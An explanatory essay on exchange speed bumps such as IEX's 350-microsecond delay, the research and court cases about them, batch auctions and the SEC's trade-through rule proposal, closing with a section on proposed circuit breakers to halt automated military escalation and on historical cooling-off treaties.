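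The original signal predicted a fall in price when at least three exchanges left the best bid within five milliseconds, and it then stayed on for ten. Later versions use logistic regression, a statistical method that turns several measurements into one probability. The March 2017 version counts how many of eight exchanges are at the best bid and the best offer, compares these counts with their extremes over the previous millisecond, and checks whether exchanges have just joined or left. If the probability of a price change is high enough, the signal turns on for two milliseconds or until the price changes. IEX set the cut-off so that correct and false alarms would be equally common.

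Customers choose how much of this protection they want through the type of order they send:

- A midpoint peg ignores the signal, so only the coil protects it.
- A primary peg to buy waits one price step below the best bid. It will trade at the best bid when prices are steady, but not while the signal is on.
- A discretionary peg to buy tries to trade at the midpoint when it arrives. Whatever is left waits at the best bid, and drops one step lower while the signal is on.

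Other traders can't see any of these orders. In December 2016 discretionary pegs made up 37 per cent of the volume traded on IEX and midpoint pegs 27 per cent. Ordinary displayed orders had no such protection at the time. Since January 2018 IEX has also charged heavy users 0.3 cents a share for trading against displayed orders while the signal is on, which makes acting on a prediction less profitable.

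### What the studies found

The best opportunity to measure the delay's effect came in 2016, when IEX, until then a private trading venue, became a stock exchange. It moved shares to the new exchange in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. Because that order has nothing to do with how shares trade, those that had not yet moved could serve as a comparison group for those that had. *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used this phase-in to compare changes in the two groups.

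Trading costs fell on average, and fell more for shares that had previously traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection also decreased. The results were less clear for price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices. It improved on average, but among shares with a lot of earlier IEX trading, one return became a better predictor of the next, which usually means prices are adjusting to news more slowly. Zhu studied the same phase-in and also found better liquidity, better price discovery and less sniping of stale quotes, both on IEX and across the market. Because both studies examine the same event, they are not independent confirmation of each other.

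The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. IEX had used the delay on its private venue since 2013, and the change in 2016 was to its legal status, which obliged other exchanges to respect its displayed prices. Hu suggests that the gains may have come from a decline in "sweep risk", the danger to a waiting order when a trader sends orders to many exchanges at once to take everything on offer. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) reports that such sweeps decreased and that IEX's contribution to price discovery remained small. Hu was also working at the SEC, which had approved the exchange. His study is good evidence that letting IEX into the national market did no harm and probably helped, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the 350-microsecond delay.

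Peng and colleagues compared IEX with nine other large exchanges over 56 trading days in early 2017. They used the 97 shares that still existed from a standard research sample of 120, and a separate group of very large companies. To measure adverse selection, they checked the midpoint some seconds after each trade. If someone buys when the midpoint is $10.01 and it is $10.03 fifteen seconds later, the seller has lost about 0.2 per cent by selling too early.

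IEX was among the exchanges with the lowest adverse selection in shares of small and medium-sized companies. For large companies, it did better than most exchanges only within the first five seconds after a trade. The researchers had expected a weaker result for large companies because quotes in their shares change so often that one exchange leaving the best bid doesn't reliably predict the next price. The signal therefore misses more of the price moves.

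This comparison has weaknesses that Hu's does not. Exchanges attract different customers, and IEX may have low adverse selection partly because better-informed traders go elsewhere. The data also don't record who started each trade, so researchers have to infer it from the price. The inference is least reliable at the midpoint, where much of IEX's trading takes place.

Estimates of the harm done by latency arbitrage also differ. Rosenbaum cites an estimate by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that it costs investors about $5 billion a year in one part of the global market alone. A study whose abstract Markets Media reprinted examined trades priced from the public data feed, which is slower than the feeds that exchanges sell. It found that traders who took standing quotes at those older prices gained only $0.0003 a share on average, and it found little evidence that fast traders had placed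 the orders. Small gains per share add up across a whole market, but the study weakens the idea that anyone who relies on slow data is easy to exploit.

Delays may also fail to reduce spending on speed. *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) describes a market in which the same fast firms make markets and snipe each other's stale quotes. In this model, a longer delay can make them want to buy more speed. The gap between buying and selling prices can also narrow while adverse selection gets worse, so a narrower gap does not prove that a delay has worked. Hu avoids this problem by reporting adverse selection separately.

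### From shares to options

Critics of IEX's application to become an exchange objected that a deliberate delay would violate SEC rules requiring exchanges to respond to orders immediately. When the SEC approved the exchange, it reinterpreted "immediately" to permit very short delays. In 2020 it also let IEX use its repricing for publicly visible orders, through a new order type called the discretionary limit order.

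Citadel Securities, a market maker and one of the largest high-frequency traders, challenged the 2020 decision in court. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2022, relying partly on IEX data showing that 24 per cent of all trading on the exchange took place while the crumbling quote signal was on, which was only 0.007 per cent of the day, or about 1.6 seconds. The judges thought it reasonable to conclude that many traders were timing their orders to the microsecond, and they compared latency arbitrage to a surcharge on everyone else. But the data don't show how many of those orders came from arbitrageurs. A fund that sells a large holding on all exchanges at once uses up the bids itself, and some of its orders may well reach IEX while the signal is on.

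In January 2025 IEX applied to open a second market, for options, with the same delay. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. US exchanges list about 11,000 shares but 1.5 million options, because each share has many combinations of price and date. When the share price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option quotes at once, and other traders can trade at each outdated price until its update arrives. Market makers supply more than 99 per cent of the standing orders and quotes in options, so if they protect themselves by quoting worse prices, customers have few alternatives.

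The options version of the signal uses quotes from eleven other exchanges. If it predicts a move against a market maker who has opted in to the protection, IEX cancels the quote or moves it to the expected new price. The SEC approved the plan on 18 September 2025. Citadel, which handles about 30 per cent of US trading volume in options on shares, asked the Eleventh Circuit appeals court to overturn the approval. Perera (2025), in *Citadel Securities Asks 11th Circ. To Scope SEC's IEX Order*, quotes an earlier letter in which the firm called the plan "an unprecedented quote-canceling scheme". Three options exchanges that expected to compete with IEX Options supported Citadel in court.

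Citadel objected that the protection works in only one direction. Suppose a market maker offers an option at $2.00 and the share price rises, so that the option is worth $2.10. IEX cancels or raises the offer before a fast buyer can take it. If the share price falls instead and the option is worth $1.90, IEX leaves the offer at $2.00, and a buyer who arrives at that moment pays ten cents too much. Other exchanges have to send customers to IEX when it shows the best price, so Citadel argued that those customers could not avoid what it called a "rigged game". Citadel's lawyer, Eugene Scalia, said at the April 2026 hearing that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

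On 29 May 2026 the court unanimously ruled for the SEC. Rosenbaum, who wrote the opinion, accepted that IEX treats market makers differently but pointed out that the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers must continuously quote many options, which exposes them to a risk that other traders don't bear. IEX changes their quotes by a published formula before an incoming order has matched, whether or not anyone is trying to trade against them. Some other exchanges protect market makers more crudely, by cancelling all of a firm's quotes for options on a given share.

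Citadel also argued that nobody had shown latency arbitrage to be a problem in options. Five market makers had written to the SEC to say that it was. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses from it, and another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) describes the letter writers as smaller rivals of Citadel, so they, like Citadel, had an interest in the outcome.

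The weakest part of the SEC's case concerned ordinary investors whose orders might arrive just as IEX withdraws a quote. IEX calculated that its protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average, and up to 0.2 per cent (about 47 seconds) for some options. Citadel replied that the share of orders affected matters more than the share of time, because ordinary orders may cluster when prices are moving. Citadel had no evidence that they do, but the SEC didn't check, even though it has access to a record of nearly every order in the US market. Rosenbaum held that the agency didn't have to, since it had at most 90 days to decide and the database takes in more than 400 billion records a day.

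The court was ruling on whether the SEC had met its legal requirements, which are modest. It had to accept any finding of fact that a reasonable person could reach from the evidence. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* observes that the judges deferred to the SEC both on whether a problem existed and on whether IEX's solution would work. The SEC's claim that customers will get better prices is still a forecast.

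The SEC acknowledged that IEX Options would directly benefit some of its market makers over other kinds of trader, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). Supporters of the exchange have sometimes overstated the case for it. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group, later argued in its court brief that the design gives no market participant a special advantage.

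IEX had first hoped to open its options market at the end of March 2026. The market opened on 2 October 2026, the date IEX had set once the ruling was in sight. OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, confirmed the opening three days later. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* gives a tentative schedule for adding options in six groups until 30 October. If IEX keeps to it, researchers may be able to repeat Hu's kind of comparison for options. IEX's share of US stock trading grew from about 2 per cent at the end of 2016 to more than 4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

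### What a person gains

A person watching a screen is too slow to win any of these races. Suppose a small investor has left an ordinary order on IEX to buy at $10.01, and the price falls as it did for the pension fund. If she needs a third of a second to notice and click "cancel", she sends her cancellation more than 300,000 microseconds after the fall, while the fast trader's order arrived after 450 microseconds.

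A longer coil would not help her either, because her cancellation has to pass through it too. If the coil held every message for one second, the fast trader's order would arrive about 1.0001 seconds after the fall and her cancellation about 1.33 seconds after it, so she would still lose by a third of a second.

She does gain if she uses a midpoint peg. She still decides whether to buy, how many shares to buy and the most she will pay, but IEX's computer sets the price from one moment to the next. The pension fund escaped the fast trader in the same way, and no one at the fund had to act after the price fell. On IEX Options the repricing is available only to market makers, so other investors will benefit only if market makers respond by offering better prices.

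If an advice-only trading firm's staff had to approve every price change, the firm could not use pegged orders, and the IEX delay would not protect its quotes.

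## What happens when only some exchanges slow down?

A trader who dislikes the IEX delay can buy the same shares on any of 16 other US exchanges. The delay therefore slows only part of the market, and a slow exchange may lose business to faster ones. Trades on other exchanges can also reveal that an order is coming while it waits in the delay.

### TSX Alpha's random delay

On 21 September 2015 the owner of the Toronto Stock Exchange relaunched one of its smaller exchanges as TSX Alpha, which began holding almost every incoming message for a random one to three milliseconds. Market makers could pay a higher fee to place and cancel standing orders without delay, if the orders could not trade on arrival and were above a minimum size, usually 500 or 700 shares.

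Suppose four exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 1,000 shares at $20.01, and a pension fund's broker sends four orders at once to buy all 4,000. Three orders trade after 0.3 milliseconds. The fourth reaches Alpha at the same moment, but Alpha's delay holds it until between 1.3 and 3.3 milliseconds after the broker sent it. A fast market maker on Alpha sees the other trades at 0.5 milliseconds, guesses that someone is buying a large amount, and cancels its offer by 0.8 milliseconds. The fund gets 3,000 shares and has to pay $20.02 or more for the rest.

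The broker can't easily solve this by staggering its orders. If the delay were fixed, as at IEX, the broker could send the slow exchange's order early so that all four arrived together. With a random delay, an order sent early enough to avoid arriving late may arrive two milliseconds before the others, and market makers on the other exchanges can then cancel their quotes.

In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found that fast market makers on Alpha did cancel in this way after seeing trades on other exchanges. Large orders became less likely to trade in full on Alpha. Small orders, which mostly come from retail investors, moved towards Alpha because they rarely need more shares than one exchange offers and Alpha had started paying brokers a rebate for trading against standing orders. Alpha's share of Canadian trading fell from just under 15 per cent to about 4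 per cent in the first week, then recovered to 8 or 9 per cent by December.

The rebate alone could have attracted small orders, so Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly the same fees and market share but no delay. Trading on the two differed only when orders exempt from the delay were present on Alpha. At those times, fast market makers earned over a cent a share more on Alpha than on CX-2, after accounting for price changes following each trade. Slower traders did worse on Alpha. Only firms that could respond in under a millisecond could use the exemption, so the delay helped firms that were already fast.

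Orders that Alpha's market makers avoided, often those that come just before a price change, traded on other exchanges. Market makers there widened the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover the losses, while those on Alpha did not narrow theirs. The exemption does little for a market maker that alone offers the best price, because it has no earlier trade on another exchange to react to. Chen and colleagues concluded that the delay raised trading costs across the market. Almost all of the effect was in higher-priced shares with few standing orders, where a single large order is most likely to move the price.

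### The study that found no harm

Anderson and colleagues, a team from Canada's trading regulator and its central bank, studied the same relaunch and reached a milder conclusion. According to *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, a research review by Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), the team found a neutral to slightly positive effect on the Canadian market as a whole. Investors paid slightly less to trade, and more shares were on offer at the best prices. The team attributed this to Alpha's larger share of retail trading. They thought the relaunch sorted investors by how much they cared about speed without splitting the market into separate pools.

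Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Anderson and colleagues assessed the whole relaunch, including the rebate, while Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the delay. A rebate that attracts small investors could offset harm that the delay does to large ones. A market-wide average can also hide a loss confined to some shares, especially when the exchange responsible handles less than a tenth of trading.

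These differences don't fully reconcile the two results, because the teams also disagree about whether trading costs across the whole market rose or fell. The evidence on who gained is better. CX-2 provides a close comparison for Alpha, but there was no second Canadian market without the relaunch to compare with the whole market. Chen and colleagues used similar US shares to rule out worldwide causes, a useful but less direct comparison. It is fairly safe to say that the delay moved money from large investors and slower market makers to fast ones, but it is still uncertain whether the market as a whole lost.

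Results from Europe suggest that slowing one exchange need not harm its rivals. In 2019 the German exchange Eurex introduced a delay of one or three milliseconds for orders that would trade against standing quotes in some share options. According to Aramian and Comerton-Forde, the French market regulator found that trading costs fell both on Eurex and on Euronext, a rival without the delay. The regulator cautioned that the effect on Euronext needed confirming over time. One explanation it suggested is that fast traders moved to Euronext and competed with each other there.

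Aquis, another European exchange, went further in 2016 by banning firms that trade on their own account from taking standing orders, which for those firms amounts to an infinite delay. The ban applies to a type of firm, so a trader cannot escape it by becoming faster. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a study by Qu that found the gap between buying and selling prices on Aquis was 11 per cent narrower and adverse selection was 16 per cent lower, with no harm to other exchanges.

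### The New York Stock Exchange's copy

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opposed IEX's application and later copied its delay. In a February 2016 letter to the SEC, NYSE general counsel Elizabeth King argued that the delay would give IEX a benefit other exchanges did not have. After the SEC approved IEX that June, the NYSE proposed a 350-microsecond delay for a smaller exchange, NYSE American, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports. Nasdaq and the Chicago Stock Exchange also proposed delayed order types.

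NYSE American introduced the delay in July 2017. Like IEX, it exempted the repricing of hidden pegged orders, but Zhu found that the effects were very different. The NYSE removed the delay in late 2019, and NYSE American still operates without it.

IEX had built its whole business around protecting slower orders. The NYSE's owner also ran faster exchanges, so the delay was one product among several, and the company could drop it with little loss. The Chicago proposal never took effect. SEC staff approved it on 18 October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later.

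### Betfair's delay of several seconds

All these delays are too short for a person to use, but Betfair, a British betting exchange, has one that is long enough. Its customers bet against each other, with one posting odds and another accepting them. During a match, Betfair holds each new bet for several seconds before pairing it with an opposing bet, but customers can immediately withdraw odds they have already posted.

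Suppose Betfair delays each new bet by five seconds, and a man watching tennis on TV has posted odds on one of the players. She loses an important point. One second later, a spectator beside the court places a bet against his odds, which Betfair can match no sooner than six seconds after the point. The picture runs three seconds behind and the man needs two more seconds to react, so he withdraws his odds five seconds after the point and loses nothing. If the picture ran six seconds behind, he would need eight seconds to withdraw them, and the bet could already have been matched.

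IEX delays cancellations as well as new orders, but Betfair delays only new bets. Betfair's delay therefore gives the person who posted the odds extra time to cancel them, and it protects them if it is longer than the head start a spectator at the event gets by seeing the action first.

Economists who study financial exchanges call this kind of rule a non-cancellation delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde describe a model by Baldauf and Mollner in which the delay lets slower market makers withdraw outdated quotes before fast traders can exploit them. It also gives investors more reason to research companies, since fast traders find it harder to profit by anticipating their orders. In an experiment by Khapko and Zoican, participants spent 20 per cent less on speed when market makers could cancel without delay, but as much as before when the delay applied to everything. Whether the delay was fixed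 or random made no difference.

Alpha let market makers cancel orders without waiting, but this gave them a head start of at most three milliseconds, so only those with fast software benefited. Five seconds is enough time for an attentive person to react, but software has the same five seconds and monitors continuously.

The protection puts whoever accepts the odds at a disadvantage. If the match turns in their favour during the delay, the odds may disappear, but if it turns against them, the bet usually goes through. Citadel made the same complaint about IEX's options market. Betfair's customers have less reason than share traders to leave over the delay, since online bookmakers commonly hold live bets for a few seconds too.

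### Auctions instead of a race

If an exchange delays every order except cancellations, someone is still racing to cancel. Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed batch auctions, which match all the orders from a short interval at one price and so remove most of the reward for winning a race.

Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.02, and news then makes them worth $10.10 each. In continuous trading, the first trader to arrive buys them at $10.02 and gains eight cents a share, or $8. A trader who arrives a microsecond later gets nothing, even if she would have paid more.

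With batch auctions, the market maker can usually change its offer before the interval ends. If the news comes too late for that, the fast traders still have to compete on price. If three of them bid $10.08, $10.09 and $10.10 for 100 shares each, and only 100 shares are on offer, two traders still want the shares at $10.09, so the auction price has to rise to $10.10. The market maker receives the new value of the shares even though it never changed its offer, and the winning trader gains nothing from being fast.

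Faster technology alone doesn't end the race to trade first. Cramton, Budish and Shim compared the E-Mini, a stock index future, with the largest fund that tracks the same index. When one price moved before the other, the median opportunity to profit from the gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, even though traders had spent heavily to become faster.

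### Why exchanges that sell speed don't adopt auctions

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, use a mathematical model to explain why the big exchanges haven't introduced batch auctions, even though an exchange that did should attract business if the auctions save market makers money.

A US share can trade on any exchange, and brokers' software compares prices on all of them, so an exchange that raises its trading fee quickly loses orders. Competition has pushed the average fee down to about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. But a trader racing to a stale quote on Nasdaq needs Nasdaq's fast data feed and a computer in Nasdaq's data centre, which no other exchange can sell. Every exchange therefore has a monopoly on fast access to itself. This earns it a share of the profits from latency arbitrage, but not all of them,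 because trading firms can threaten to take their business elsewhere.

An exchange that switched to batch auctions would give up the income it earns from selling speed. But its market makers would no longer lose money to faster traders, so they could offer better prices, and brokers would send the exchange more orders. It could then charge a higher trading fee and still be cheaper overall. If a rival also switched, competition would push that fee back down, and neither exchange would have much speed left to sell.

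The table gives invented yearly profits for two exchanges, A and B.

| | B keeps continuous trading | B adopts auctions |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps continuous trading | A $10m, B $10m | A $0, B $15m |
| A adopts auctions | A $15m, B $0 | A $1m, B $1m |

Exchange A would earn $5 million more if it alone adopted auctions. B would then copy it, because earning $1 million is better than earning nothing, and each would end up $9 million worse off than at the start. If each expects the other to copy it, neither wants to go first. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, although here investors lose when the exchanges avoid it.

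A newcomer with no speed business to protect has more reason to try. But it has to pay for the design and regulatory approval, and it may have little time to earn the money back before others copy it. Budish, Lee and Shim suggest that a regulator could help by lowering those costs or keeping imitators out for a while, without forcing every exchange to change.

IEX's history fits parts of the model. A newcomer introduced the delay, and within a year a large exchange that had opposed it proposed a copy. But the copy did not drive IEX's fees to zero, and IEX has grown since. Aramian and Comerton-Forde give a simpler reason why few exchanges have slowed down: high-frequency traders supply much of their volume and might leave.

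### The rule that sends orders to IEX

US law has helped slow exchanges. Since 2005 the trade-through rule, Rule 611 of the SEC's market regulations, has generally prevented exchanges and brokers from filling an order at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. For example, if one exchange shows an offer at $29.99, another cannot sell the share at $30.00 without first sending an order to take that offer (Mondaq, 2026). If IEX has the $29.99 offer, the order has to go through the coil.

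The rule covers only quotes that traders can reach immediately and automatically, without a programmed delay. IEX qualifies because the SEC disregards delays of less than one millisecond. Canada has a similar rule but stopped applying it to Alpha when Alpha introduced its longer delay, so brokers could ignore Alpha's prices.

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611. Its proposal, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), says the rule helped raise the number of stock exchanges from eight in 2005 to 17. Since any exchange might show the best price, brokers have to connect to all of them and monitor their data. Mondaq reports the SEC's estimate that this costs a broker about $5.7 million a year. The agency also argues that the rule harms institutions with large orders, because having to trade against small quotes on many exchanges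 reveals what they are doing. Market makers on Alpha exploited the same kind of information.

If the SEC abolishes the rule, a broker could leave IEX out and rely on its general duty to get customers the best terms reasonably available. It might decide that a slightly better price is not worth the delay or the risk that the quote disappears. This would also affect hidden trading on IEX, because a broker that connects to IEX for its displayed quotes can easily send it other orders as well. Hidden orders, which the rule has never covered, were involved in about 80 per cent of IEX's trading in 2017.

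Chen and colleagues found that Alpha's loss of legal protection had little effect on where brokers sent their orders. But Alpha had just started paying brokers a rebate, which gave them another reason to use it, so the finding may not carry over to IEX.

Abolishing the trade-through rule would also make it harder for a newcomer with a better design to grow. In the model of Budish, Lee and Shim, an exchange that adopts auctions wins business because orders go wherever the price is best, which the rule helps to ensure. Without it, large brokers might not connect to a small exchange until it had become big. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the SEC expects small and new exchanges to find growth harder, although it doesn't expect any to close. The SEC predicts that about four small or medium-sized brokers would disconnect from each of five small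 exchanges. Ten of the 17 exchanges each handle less than 1 per cent of trading by value. IEX is bigger than those, so it is in a stronger position.

Slow exchanges might gain some freedom in return. An exchange that delays orders by more than one millisecond loses the protection of the trade-through rule. If no exchange had that protection, one could propose a ten-millisecond delay, or batch auctions, without putting itself at a legal disadvantage to its rivals. It would still need the SEC's approval, and it would have to attract orders by the quality of its prices alone.

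The proposal has divided the industry. Corso (2026) reports that some of the largest exchanges asked the SEC in August to wait until it had considered the effects on the wider market. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade body, supported the aim of reducing complexity but warned that other rules depend on the ones the SEC wants to remove. Citadel Securities, which had tried to stop IEX's options market in court, urged the SEC to keep the rule.

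The SEC had not made a final decision by late October 2026. Gayed reports that Jamie Selway, the head of its trading division, told an industry meeting on 20 October that a decision would probably come in the first quarter of 2027. The agency had received about 1,200 comments, and Selway expected it to consider the minimum steps between prices and limits on exchange fees at the same time. The proposal does not affect IEX's new options market, because options have a separate trade-through rule.

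## Could a forced pause stop a military escalation?

A financial exchange can delay an order because every order passes through its computer. Two opposing armies share no such computer, and no authority above them can make both stop. Some researchers and officers still want a military version of the circuit breaker, because they fear that automated forces could draw each other into a war before people had time to intervene.

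### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has made the best-known case for the fear that combat could become too fast for people to control. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race, but that militaries could still race for speed. A military that lets machines decide can respond faster, so its rivals have to automate too or fall behind, even if everyone believes that people and machines together make better decisions. Eventually combat outpaces human judgement, and leaders who want to end the war can't decide as fast as their own forces act.

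The term "flash war" is modelled on the flash crash of 2010. In 2015 Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* illustrated the danger with two Amazon booksellers who let software price their copies of a textbook about flies. One program always charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other always charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Both programs followed their owners' instructions exactly. Each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27, enough to take a $100 book to $23.6 million in 52 rounds, and one seller did eventually ask that much. Two automated forces that each answered an attack with a slightly stronger one would escalate in the same way.

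People who noticed the loop might still be unable to stop it. Defense One describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' automated cyber defences are attacking each other's networks. Operators in one country could de-escalate by switching theirs off, but the other country could then exploit the gap. Countries have much less reason to stop alone than trading firms do, because a firm that switches off its software in a crash protects itself from further bad trades, while a country that stops fighting first may lose the war.

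No war is known to have started like this. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there aren't really any historical examples of accidental wars, although leaders have often miscalculated. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, but crews have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. The accidents he mentions, in which US Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces in 2003, involved no enemy system that could have fired back. The argument that a flash war could happen therefore depends heavily on the comparison with markets.

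### What markets have and battlefields lack

Scharre acknowledges that a financial regulator can force competitors to accept a halt that benefits them all, whereas countries would have to agree on one themselves. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) makes the same point about circuit breakers, and Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no good way to call a timeout. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how it would work in practice.

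Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades afterwards, but no one can cancel a missile strike.

In one respect, though, war should be easier to interrupt than trading, because weapons take time to arrive. Scharre estimates that missiles might need 20 minutes to reach their targets, an exchange of missile attacks could last several hours, and even a rapid ground invasion would take days. AI will not change these times much. Suppose a missile flies for 20 minutes and commanders take ten minutes to decide on a reply. If software decides in one second instead, each round shortens from 30 minutes to about 20. For a short-range drone that flies for 20 seconds, the same software shortens each round from over ten minutes to 21 seconds, making the fighting about 30 times as fast.

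A flash war is therefore most plausible where decisions take up most of the time, as in close-range drone fights or cyberspace. Scharre expected cyber operations to be automated much sooner than other kinds of warfare. He thought something close to machine-speed war in physical combat might be 30 or 40 years away, mainly because militaries are slow to change how they fight. Political pressure could shorten that timeline. In January 2026, US secretary of war Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force, according to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute.

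### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton have proposed a military circuit breaker in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They doubt that human oversight is enough to prevent runaway escalation. Suppose an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that links Poland to Lithuania, and lists several ways to respond, and commanders have a few minutes to decide. They can't check the warning or consult their plans that quickly, so they may simply approve what the system recommends.

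Brown, Gould and Hamilton would start by measuring escalation. A stock exchange can use the price of an index, but a war has no such number, so they suggest building an "escalation metric" from several quantities:

- how fast the number of combatants is growing
- how far the fighting has spread to new fronts
- how many different kinds of weapon are in use

An international treaty would then require every military AI system to contain a breaker tied to this metric. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breakers would trip in all autonomous weapons and AI decision systems on every side. Offensive action would pause or scale back for a time. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

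The three authors admit that a traditional circuit breaker depends on central control, which combat lacks, so they propose putting the breaker inside the weapons. They cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the global ban on chemical weapons, as a precedent for the treaty. They also want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalating conflicts and test whether such breakers would work. Their main evidence so far is the 2010 crash, for which they blame high-frequency traders more firmly than the trading records support.

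Putting the breaker in each weapon creates a communication problem. One reason to make a drone autonomous is that it can carry on when the enemy jams its radio link. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz point out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that commanders cannot recall a drone whose link is jammed if politicians agree to a ceasefire. Slow communication caused a similar problem in the War of 1812, when armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed the treaty to end the war. A drone could calculate the metric itself, but only from what its own sensors had picked up. Engineers could instead make it stop whenever it lost contact, but then an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link.

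The effect on forces that don't use AI is also unclear. If the breaker is only in AI systems, artillery crews who aim and fire their own guns can continue during the pause. A state that uses AI only for advice would be partly covered, because the breaker also applies to decision systems. Its officers would gain time to catch up with a faster enemy but might lose their software's advice on how to attack.

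Surveillance during a pause helps commanders understand the situation, but it also helps them find targets. The side with better sensors could use the pause to prepare its next attack and launch it as soon as the pause ends. Stock exchanges reopen with an auction that removes most of that kind of advantage, but there is no similar way to restart a battle.

A coming pause might also have a magnet effect on commanders. A general who sees the metric approaching the threshold for a pause has a reason to use his drones before the pause begins, like a trader who sells before a halt.

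### Staying below the trigger

Brown, Gould and Hamilton themselves object that an aggressor could achieve its main goals while staying below the trigger. For example, if the breaker trips when a measure of escalation rises by more than 10 per cent in an hour, an attacker could raise it by 5 per cent an hour. The breaker would never trip, but the measure would more than triple in a day. The price bands on US shares also miss large moves that happen slowly.

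As remedies, they suggest that the metric could account for subtler kinds of aggression and that defenders could be allowed to respond in proportion. They acknowledge that a defender might suffer some tactical defeats, but consider these worth accepting to stop a skirmish from becoming a wider war.

A more sensitive metric would catch more slow attacks, but it would also halt operations over minor incidents. US exchanges faced this trade-off when they only had to track a single, publicly known number, and they still had to change their thresholds several times. Two enemies would have to agree on how to count soldiers and fronts that each is trying to hide from the other.

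The exception for defenders is harder to justify. Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, so the software would need some way to tell who started it. Even responses meant to be proportional can escalate a conflict. Suppose each side answers every attack with one it considers equal, but overestimates the harm it has suffered by 20 per cent. Each reply is then 1.2 times as strong as the attack before it, and the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original attack. A breaker that lets both sides keep responding may therefore fail to stop the escalation.

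A country's willingness to accept the tactical losses from a pause depends on what is at stake. Suppose an invader captures a port in three hours and the circuit breaker trips in the fourth. The pause then delays the defender's counterattack while the invader digs in. A government might accept that in a clash over uninhabited rocks, but is unlikely to accept it for its only large port. Small countries with strong neighbours can foresee this and may refuse to sign the treaty.

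The case for a forced pause is strongest for accidental clashes that neither government wanted, because both would welcome an excuse to stop. A deliberate attacker gains little from a pause unless it comes just after the attack has succeeded.

### A year to cool off

Long before computers, governments tried to require a delay before war. In 1913 William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, began negotiating treaties that required countries to have a dispute investigated before they fought over it. The Commoner, Bryan's newspaper, dates the first treaty, with El Salvador, to 7 August 1913 and compares the texts of twenty.

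One of these treaties, in the U.S. State Department's historical collection, sends disputes "of every nature whatsoever" to a five-member commission if diplomacy and earlier arbitration agreements have failed to settle them. Each government chooses two members, and the two governments choose the fifth together. Neither country may declare war or begin hostilities until the commission has reported. The 1914 treaty with Britain, in the archive of the UK's foreign ministry (FCDO), gives the commission a year from the start of its investigation, unless both governments agree on a different period. After the report, each country may act as it likes.

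Supporters thought the delay would do the most to prevent war. *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a law journal comment from the time, calculated that diplomacy and investigation together would take more than a year, by which time the countries "would have cooled off". The commission could only report, but the comment predicted that its report would settle most disputes anyway. The plan also allowed the commission to offer its services without a request, since an angry government finds it hard to propose an investigation. An automatic trading halt has the same advantage of not needing a request.

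A year is also long enough to prepare for war. The first five treaties therefore barred both countries from expanding their armed forces during the investigation, unless a third country threatened them. The sixth, with the Netherlands, and nearly all the later ones left out that rule, so countries could prepare for war without limit during the year in which they had promised not to fight.

History provides little evidence of whether the Bryan treaties prevented wars. The US was unlikely to fight most of the countries that signed them. Germany, which the US went to war with in 1917, never signed one. The US and Chile used their treaty in the early 1990s, but only to settle compensation for a political assassination in Washington.

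The League of Nations Covenant of 1919 applied a similar idea to all the League's members. Under Article 12 they had to submit serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, then wait three months after the decision or report before going to war. The Council had six months to report, so the whole delay could last nine months. Unlike the Bryan treaties, the Covenant also required the other members to punish a country that broke the rule by cutting off trade with it.

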